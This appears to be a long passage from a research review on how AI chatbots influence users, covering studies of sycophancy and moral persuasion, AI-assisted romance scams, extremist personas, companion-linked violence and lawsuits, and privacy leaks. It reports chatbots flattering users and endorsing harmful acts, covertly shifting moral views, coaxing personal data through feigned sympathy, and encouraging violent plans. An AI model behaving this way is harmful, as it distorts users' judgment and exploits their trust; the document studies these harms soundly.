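The rates for the first and third sets also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts clearly approved or disapproved. If 47% of those approved, the model endorsed the act in about one in ten of all its replies, which is still a high rate for acts such as forging signatures.

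Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote to the other person. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the endorsed group differed from the criticised group on scales from 1 to 7.

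| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the history and had presumably already formed a view. Even there, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had endorsed them. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's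 point of view.

A warm tone did not strengthen these effects. This is some evidence against the idea that warmth makes users more compliant, although reading a friendly paragraph from a stranger is very different from months of attachment to an AI companion. People trusted replies less when they were labeled as written by an AI, but the replies influenced them just as much.

People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Developers who train chatbots on user approval will therefore tend to reward flattery. Many people described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had more effect on those who saw the adviser as objective.

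### Flattery compared with what?

All three experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so the gap might have arisen because endorsement made people more stubborn, criticism made them more humble, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, asking people about their own behaviour and their willingness to make amends. But the result suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come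 from the criticism. If so, flattery harms users mainly by withholding a correction they needed, which is still a loss to someone who asked for advice because she wasn't sure she had behaved well.

The human baseline is also open to dispute. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, so almost any adviser would seem flattering by comparison. Cheng and colleagues report that their results also held against judgments from paid online participants. Maier and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which people discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. By Cheng and colleagues' criteria, the AI affirmed 87% of the people it advised, while human advisers affirmed 47%. Neither the AI nor the human advisers often challenged people outright. People therefore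 often flatter each other too, but the gap remained large in this fairer comparison.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

One biased adviser matters less if friends and relatives offer other views. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a flattering chatbot weakens this safeguard. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging.

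People with the flattering chatbot became more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale, and by the end they were nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot. They also intended more strongly to follow its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people as before.

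The flattering chatbot changed where people wanted to go for advice, but it did not make them less intellectually humble or more certain of their views than the neutral one did. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of flattery makes people generally arrogant. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. If people don't raise a problem with their friends as a result, they miss the chance to hear them disagree.

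Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Chatbots that argue for a moral view

A chatbot can also move people towards a position they did not start with. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the footbridge version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger to his death to save five others. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing him.

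When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Removing the argument did not change these figures significantly (77% and 23%). The figures were also similar when the researchers attributed the advice to a "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma, and that a chatbot's skill at arguing matters little.

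The experiment took place in May 2023 and used advice ChatGPT had written in December 2022. By the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT's answers identified the problem and didn't take sides. The scenario is also remote from daily life, and probably few participants had firm views on it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used similar dilemmas and found that more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments. No group read counterarguments from a human, so the study can't show that the AI was more persuasive than a person.

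*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such shifts last, using two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

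Half of the dilemmas described a harmful act with large benefits, and half described a similar act with smaller ones. Someone who cares only about rules should reject both, while someone who cares only about consequences should reject just the second kind. The standard method uses this difference to score the two inclinations separately:

U = P(reject, small benefit) − P(reject, large benefit)

D = P(reject, large benefit) / (1 − U)

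U is the inclination to judge by consequences, and D is the inclination to follow rules. A person who rejects the harm in 90% of the small-benefit dilemmas and 50% of the large-benefit ones has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in following rules and 0.98 in judging by consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in rule-following had shrunk by about two-fifths, though the paper's abstract describes the decay as slight. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of applying a new principle.

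In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues asked about 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on guns. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more inclined to follow rules, and people with that inclination were less willing to vote for any of the policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no such indirect effect on voting. Only the first step, from chatbot to moral inclination, was randomised. The link between moral inclination and policy views is a correlation, so the finding about politics is weaker than the finding about dilemmas.

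Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested covert persuasion on more everyday wrongs, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work. Fifty-three people rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and were 6.8 at follow-up. Among the 26 people with ratings it had tried to raise, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

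This design has a statistical problem called regression to the mean. When people rate the same thing again, very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, because some of the extremeness was chance. The chatbot was supposed to produce the same pattern. The comparison ratings averaged about 5.4, near the middle of the scale, so their average wouldn't show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided the problem. Participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect.

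### Suggestions while writing

AI can influence people's opinions without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions these people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

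*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people who received biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias beforehand or afterwards did not reduce the shift.

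*Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions, offers a possible explanation. Writers who receive AI suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and evaluate and develop the suggestions instead. Someone writing about the forest might never recall the walks he took there. The third distortion in Sharma and colleagues' example can therefore lead to the second, if a person who lets AI write his comment then comes to agree with it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines the effect on readers, whose impression of the writer's views can change when AI has helped with the text.

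### From judgments to behaviour

A shift on a rating scale matters less if people still behave the same way. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Those who had discussed the decision with the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who had received no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, although participants had found the AI far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers.

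The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds, and the conversations with the AI lasted only about four minutes. But the advice itself may explain the result, because the AI adapted to the people it was advising and so gave them little reason to change their minds. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did.

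People report acting on personal advice from AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to spend 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about either a problem with their health, career or relationships, or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, and the figure was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. In the hobbies group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, so part of the 75.6% may reflect how people answer such questions, or trivial suggestions that anyone might follow. Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

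### When deferring is reasonable

Taking advice on trust does not in itself distort moral judgment. Sharma and colleagues accept that children rightly defer to their parents, and that adults sometimes choose to defer to others. A person may sensibly let a knowledgeable adviser settle a question she has no time to study.

Whether deferring to advice is sensible depends on the adviser. The early ChatGPT in Krügel and colleagues' experiment argued both for and against pushing the stranger in response to slightly different wordings of the same question, so following its advice was close to tossing a coin. Current models are more consistent on famous dilemmas, but the donation experiment points to another problem. If a chatbot adapts its advice to the user, someone who defers to it is partly following her own initial opinion while believing that she has received independent advice.

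AI can also give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI replies above the top-voted Reddit replies for effectiveness and warmth. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people judged AI's moral advice to be better than that of professional ethicists. Public ratings are weak evidence of quality because flattery raises them, but the experts had no personal stake in the replies. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot also led more people to apologise than the flattering one did. A chatbot that can disagree with people may therefore improve their judgment.

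### Whose values count as authentic?

Researchers need some idea of what a judgment would have been without AI advice before they can call it distorted. Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, and hold that each person must discover their own. But people often discover what they value by talking to others. If a man decides after a long conversation with a chatbot that his career matters less to him than his children, he may have learned something about himself or absorbed the chatbot's view, and the transcript could look the same either way.

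Regret alone doesn't show whether AI advice has distorted someone's judgment. People sometimes regret decisions that were right, such as leaving a bad relationship, and a person whose values have changed for the worse may never regret the change.

Experiments can partly solve this problem. In Krügel and colleagues' study, 70% of people approved of pushing the stranger after reading ChatGPT's argument for it, compared with 27% after reading its argument against. Since the researchers assigned the advice at random, at least 43% of people would probably have given a different answer if they had read the opposite advice. We can tell that their answers didn't all express a settled conviction, even without knowing their true values. But they may have had no conviction for the advice to distort. Researchers could test this better by returning to people weeks later, telling them which side the chatbot's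 advice had supported, showing them the best case for the other side and asking which judgment they stood by.

Researchers also use standards that can conflict. Cheng and colleagues judge a reply by whether it endorses behaviour that most people condemn, while Sharma and colleagues ask whether the user's judgment remains the user's own. Suppose a man kept someone waiting out of spite and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. A firm "yes" does well by the first standard but badly by the second if he habitually accepts such verdicts without thinking. Asking him how the wait felt to the other person might satisfy both, although Cheng and colleagues' participants often interpreted replies that withheld judgment as approval.

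## Misuse by outsiders and users, and harm to minors

A flattering chatbot can distort someone's judgment without anyone intending it. Fraudsters and extremists can also use chatbots deliberately to win people's trust, and users can themselves use companions for harmful purposes. Much of the evidence concerns what chatbots write in these situations, and less of it shows how the people who read it are affected.

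### Romance fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside such operations, many of them trafficking survivors forced to work as scammers.

Junior workers in scam operations contact large numbers of strangers, drop those who seem poor or sceptical, and text the rest daily until they gain their trust. A senior specialist then takes over to get the money. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the stages before this handover, which consist mostly of scripted texting. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that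 AI ran from start to finish. The main reason for this was that forced labour was still cheaper.

Gressel and colleagues compared AI with human operators by having 22 people text two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One stranger was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a human. Both followed plans based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

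Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007) and felt more connected to it (p = 0.020), although they did not rate it as significantly more reliable. About six more people installed the app the AI recommended than the human partner's (46% versus 18%). Participants also sent the AI at least 70% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The study is small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Factors other than trust could also have widened the gap. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which may have appealed to fewer people. Experienced scammers might also do better than briefly trained staff. Installing a free app is also very different from handing over savings. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, greater trust in the AI did not lead people to make different choices about real money.

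Still, the result shows that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week without the stranger realizing it is an AI. The scam is also hard to detect, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. Three commercial moderation filters correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Victims can lose their savings, and a criminal who holds their intimate messages can also extort them. The scam exploits values victims already have, such as loyalty to someone they love, but the study does not show that it changes those values.

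### Extremist personas and propaganda

Some people create extremist characters on platforms where users write their own. In 2025, Graphika, a company that studies online networks, examined three kinds of harmful persona: sexualised minors, advocates of self-harm or eating disorders, and violent extremists. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that thousands of people have chatted with characters modelled on real murderers and school shooters.

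Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, talked to a Character.AI persona whose creator had described it as a senior commander of Islamic State. It tried to recruit him, according to GNET. Yet in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), he wrote that he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation. Both could be true if the creators mean their characters as jokes. John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* describes existing terrorist chatbots as "presented as fun and satirical models".

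Online-safety professionals interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) went further than Hall. They said extremist recruitment bots already exist, and that some are run by extremists while others are ordinary chatbots that encourage violence because they are sycophantic.

Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested how ten chatbots handle a user who is drifting towards extremism. They sent each one about 180 messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. They scored the replies from 1 (no risk) to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as high-risk.

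| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

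Arya, from the social network Gab, often added extremist ideas that the user had not mentioned. Among the other nine products, companions averaged 2.0 and general chatbots 1.5, but the test included only three companions, too few to show much about companions as a class. Nomi and Gemini produced 36 of the 54 high-risk replies from mainstream products, and Character.AI scored better than Gemini, so the product seems to matter at least as much as its type.

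For the mainstream chatbots, average risk rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. High-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the results measure what a user could be exposed to and don't show any effect on real users' views.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such replies change minds. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards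 made little difference.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Ethics required the researchers to correct misled participants straight away, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. The experiments also measured factual beliefs, not values.

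### Rehearsing cruelty

An AI companion lets a user act out abuse without a human victim. Someone who practises cruelty or control on a partner that never leaves may come to treat people the same way.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story of a man who began swapping racist memes with a friend as a joke and, within six months, had come to mean them. The paper argues that an AI companion could have played the friend's part. Other people often object to a cruel joke, but a companion that adapts to its only user may go along with it every time. The paper therefore suggests that companions should mildly rebuke users who break widely shared norms. The argument relies on one man's story, in which the friend was human.

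Studies of other kinds of conversation give some support for carry-over. Dunn's experiment on rehearsing difficult conversations suggests that practice with a chatbot can affect how people deal with each other, and the moral shifts that Lyu and colleagues produced partly lasted. But three weeks of flattery did not make participants less humble in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Costello and colleagues' chatbots raised belief in conspiracies but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards.

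Research on violent video games, the closest older parallel, is also divided. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed young people over time and found that those who played violent games became slightly more aggressive. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no such link among about 1,000 British teenagers. Carry-over could be more likely with companions than with most games, because the user writes the abuse in his own words and the character answers as a partner would. The purpose of a role-play also matters, since someone who has left a controlling partner could use the same scene to practise standing up to one.

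### Asking a companion to approve a plan

Users sometimes tell a companion about a plan they have already made. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested this with nine simulated users on Character.AI. Of the 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% contained a harmful reply. Harm was most common (60.3%) when the simulated user voiced a risky intention and the companion supported and mirrored it. The study attributes the harm mainly to unconditional emotional agreement, since the companion was rarely hostile.

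The best-documented real case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He said he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, and the judge's sentencing remarks, *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), set out what Chail had discussed with Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

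Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he later asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later, he told it that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. He later told a psychiatrist that being with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big part of his motivation.

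The companion did not give Chail the idea, however. He conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly as revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack but that the idea of killing the Queen had come before his illness. These findings are hard to reconcile with Dukić and colleagues' account of a prolonged relationship with the chatbot in which a fantasy grew into a belief that the killing was moral. The relationship lasted 23 days, though BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day.

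Sarai may also have helped to stop him. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, decided he was not a killer and walked up to an officer. The judge accepted that Chail had abandoned his plan after remembering the message, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

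The case therefore shows a companion encouraging a man who already meant to kill, though its words could also have discouraged him. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

### Why minors may be easier to influence

Adults can often test a bad argument against convictions they have held for years. A 13-year-old has fewer such convictions and less experience of how relationships work, and is still learning from other people's reactions what counts as cruel or fair. A companion that approves of everything provides none of those reactions. Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment fits this reasoning, since participants were easily swayed on a question about which few probably had firm views. But none of the experiments on moral advice described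 earlier compared teenagers with adults.

Value distortion is also harder to identify in teenagers. Their ideas of right and wrong change as they grow up, so teenagers have no settled values to judge a change against. Their parents' values can't serve as the standard either, because a teenager may reject those after careful thought.

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and that the test covered more than 700 responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Character.AI went further in seven cases and encouraged violence. In one of these, ASIS International reports, it suggested physically assaulting a politician the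 user disliked.

Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The testers also chose scenarios about school shootings, bombings and assassinations, which few teenagers would type. The test is good evidence that safeguards failed, but it can't show how many children receive such replies or how the replies affect them. The same limits apply to Graphika's discovery of personas promoting self-harm and eating disorders. A vulnerable teenager could encounter one, but a study of the personas' effects would have to follow the teenagers themselves.

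### Lawsuits over deaths and violence

Families have sued over deaths they believe a chatbot contributed to. Three cases have shaped much of the debate. There may have been rulings or settlements after the steps listed in the last column.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Dated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old in Florida became dependent on a Character.AI companion, which had sexualised conversations with him, before his suicide | Filed October 2024; judge let most claims proceed, May 2025; parties agreed to settle, January 2026 |
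| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT became a 16-year-old's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicide | Filed August 2025; OpenAI denied responsibility, November 2025 |
| Connecticut murder-suicide | ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, before he killed her and himself | Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, December 2025 |

None of these steps established that a chatbot caused a death. When the judge in Garcia let the case proceed, she had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. In Raine, OpenAI argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Dukić and colleagues list cases like these among "documented incidents" in which chatbots contributed to suicide or violence, but the allegations in these lawsuits have so far not been proven.

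By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Of these, 37 concern a single shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had considered warning the police about her conversations months earlier but closed her account instead, and she opened another. The plaintiffs accuse the company of encouraging the shooter as well as failing to report her.

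In October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta. In the same week, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

These cases also involve adults. In *Tell Everyone*, Cole (2026) describes a 40-year-old man who died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. A lawsuit covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to kill him.

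In the three main cases, the two boys' families describe attachment and despair, and the Connecticut suit describes a false belief. These alleged harms are mostly not value distortion.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often chatbots cause harm. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some users will die by suicide or attack someone regardless of what a chatbot writes, and families are most likely to sue when the transcripts look worst. To judge whether a chatbot caused harm in a single case, a court would need the complete chat logs, including any replies that urged the person to seek help, as well as medical records and evidence of what the person intended before the conversations began. The judge in Chail's case had most of this evidence, and it considerably changed the account of what led to his crime.

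## How intimate disclosure makes privacy breaches worse

The judge in Chail's case could follow his thinking almost day by day because his messages to Sarai had survived. Other users of AI companions leave similar records, though usually about loneliness, sex, illness or family quarrels. A user who trusts a companion tends to tell it more, and a thief, a buyer, an advertiser or the provider can then exploit what she said.

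### Why people tell chatbots so much

In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the chatbot. Comfort averaged 68.2 out of 100, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. Warm chatbots raised comfort by 2.47 points compared with reserved ones. The topic mattered more. People who discussed emotional matters scored 6.66 points higher than those who debated policy, and that gap grew from 4.15 points in the first week to 9.26 in the fourth.

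Closeness therefore seems to increase disclosure, but people were fairly comfortable even with a cold chatbot. *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) suggests one reason. People who believed a virtual interviewer was automated were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a human was operating it. The scores in Kirk and colleagues' trial measure comfort, though, and someone can feel comfortable without revealing anything sensitive.

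Other experiments looked at what people actually revealed. In *"I Hear You, I Feel You"*, Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) had 47 people talk to a chatbot for three weeks. When the chatbot shared supposed feelings and troubles of its own, people gave more intimate answers to sensitive questions. The researchers hoped to help people open up for the sake of their mental health.

The same technique works for someone with worse intentions. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to ordinary chatbots or ones with hidden instructions to collect personal information. Some of the malicious chatbots asked for it directly, some explained how the user would benefit, and others offered sympathy, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality. The malicious chatbots collected significantly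 more personal information than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach worked best, and people saw relatively little risk in it.

That approach closely resembles relationship-seeking, so a warm companion may collect intimate details even if nobody designed it to. Because the experiment used short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, it can't show how much more people reveal after months of use.

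### A record that is hard to make anonymous

Character.AI's users talk to characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Deleting the names from these chats may not hide who wrote them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which US states argued that details of a person's job, home and location can make it impossible to anonymise data by the usual methods.

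An invented example shows why. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, one in 200 is a nurse, one in 50 moved there in the past year and one in 100 has a brother in prison. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit all three is:

1,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1

A user could easily mention all three in one evening. Her colleagues would need fewer clues, because they already know where she works.

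### Leaks from companion and chatbot apps

Three incidents show how much user data can leak. Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their data has leaked, counted the accounts in the Muah.AI theft. The security news site Cybernews found the leaked data from Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two apps from the same developer. A security researcher told 404 Media about the incident at Chat & Ask AI.

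| Service | Incident | Scale | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, a companion site | Theft, September 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses | Descriptions of the companions users wanted, many of them sexual and some involving children |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, companion apps | Open server, August 2025 | Over 400,000 users and 43 million messages | Intimate chats, more than 600,000 images and videos, IP addresses |
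| Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app | Open database, reported in early 2026 | Over 25 million users and about 300 million messages | Chat histories, including questions about suicide |

The two companion apps exposed about 107 messages per user, compared with about 12 for the general chatbot app. The servers may have kept messages for different lengths of time, but the figures are consistent with companion apps holding more about each person. In both cases, the people who found the exposed data reported a badly configured system, which doesn't show that criminals had copied the data.

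Criminals had the Muah.AI data, and the security company Malwarebytes described reports that they had contacted IT workers whose addresses were in it and demanded access to their employers' systems. Leaking a user's embarrassing chats can therefore endanger other people too. These three incidents can't show how often companion apps leak data, because many leaks probably never become public.

### Advertising and other uses by the provider

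Providers can also profit from chats without losing control of them. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots for *Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* (2024). It found that the companies behind ten of them might share or sell personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising, or had privacy policies too vague to rule this out. The review assessed policies, so it doesn't establish how many of the ten sold data.

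Large companies now openly use chats for advertising. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI since 16 December 2025 to choose the advertisements and posts it shows them. It said a chat about hiking might lead to advertisements for boots, but that it would not target advertisements using conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. It matched them to the topic of the conversation, kept them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and said advertisers could not see the chats.

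These uses are not privacy breaches if they follow the terms under which people shared the information. The exclusions also cover many of the worst cases, but they depend on software recognising that a topic is sensitive. Someone who tells a chatbot that she no longer wants to go home after work may reveal that she is unhappily married without mentioning her marriage.

A company can break privacy law even if no outsider sees a chat. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data and had an inadequate privacy policy. It also found that Luka had no way to check users' ages at the time of the 2023 order, although the company claimed to exclude minors. The authority opened a separate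 inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

A company's promises about data may no longer hold if the company fails. On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

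Those assets included private chats. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The number of people is probably smaller, since one person can open several accounts. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists. Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) recounts that one such character told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

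Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Some concerned safety, such as effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors. The conditions on data included a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, and a ban on using chats to train models in ways users had not agreed to. The attorneys general also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale.

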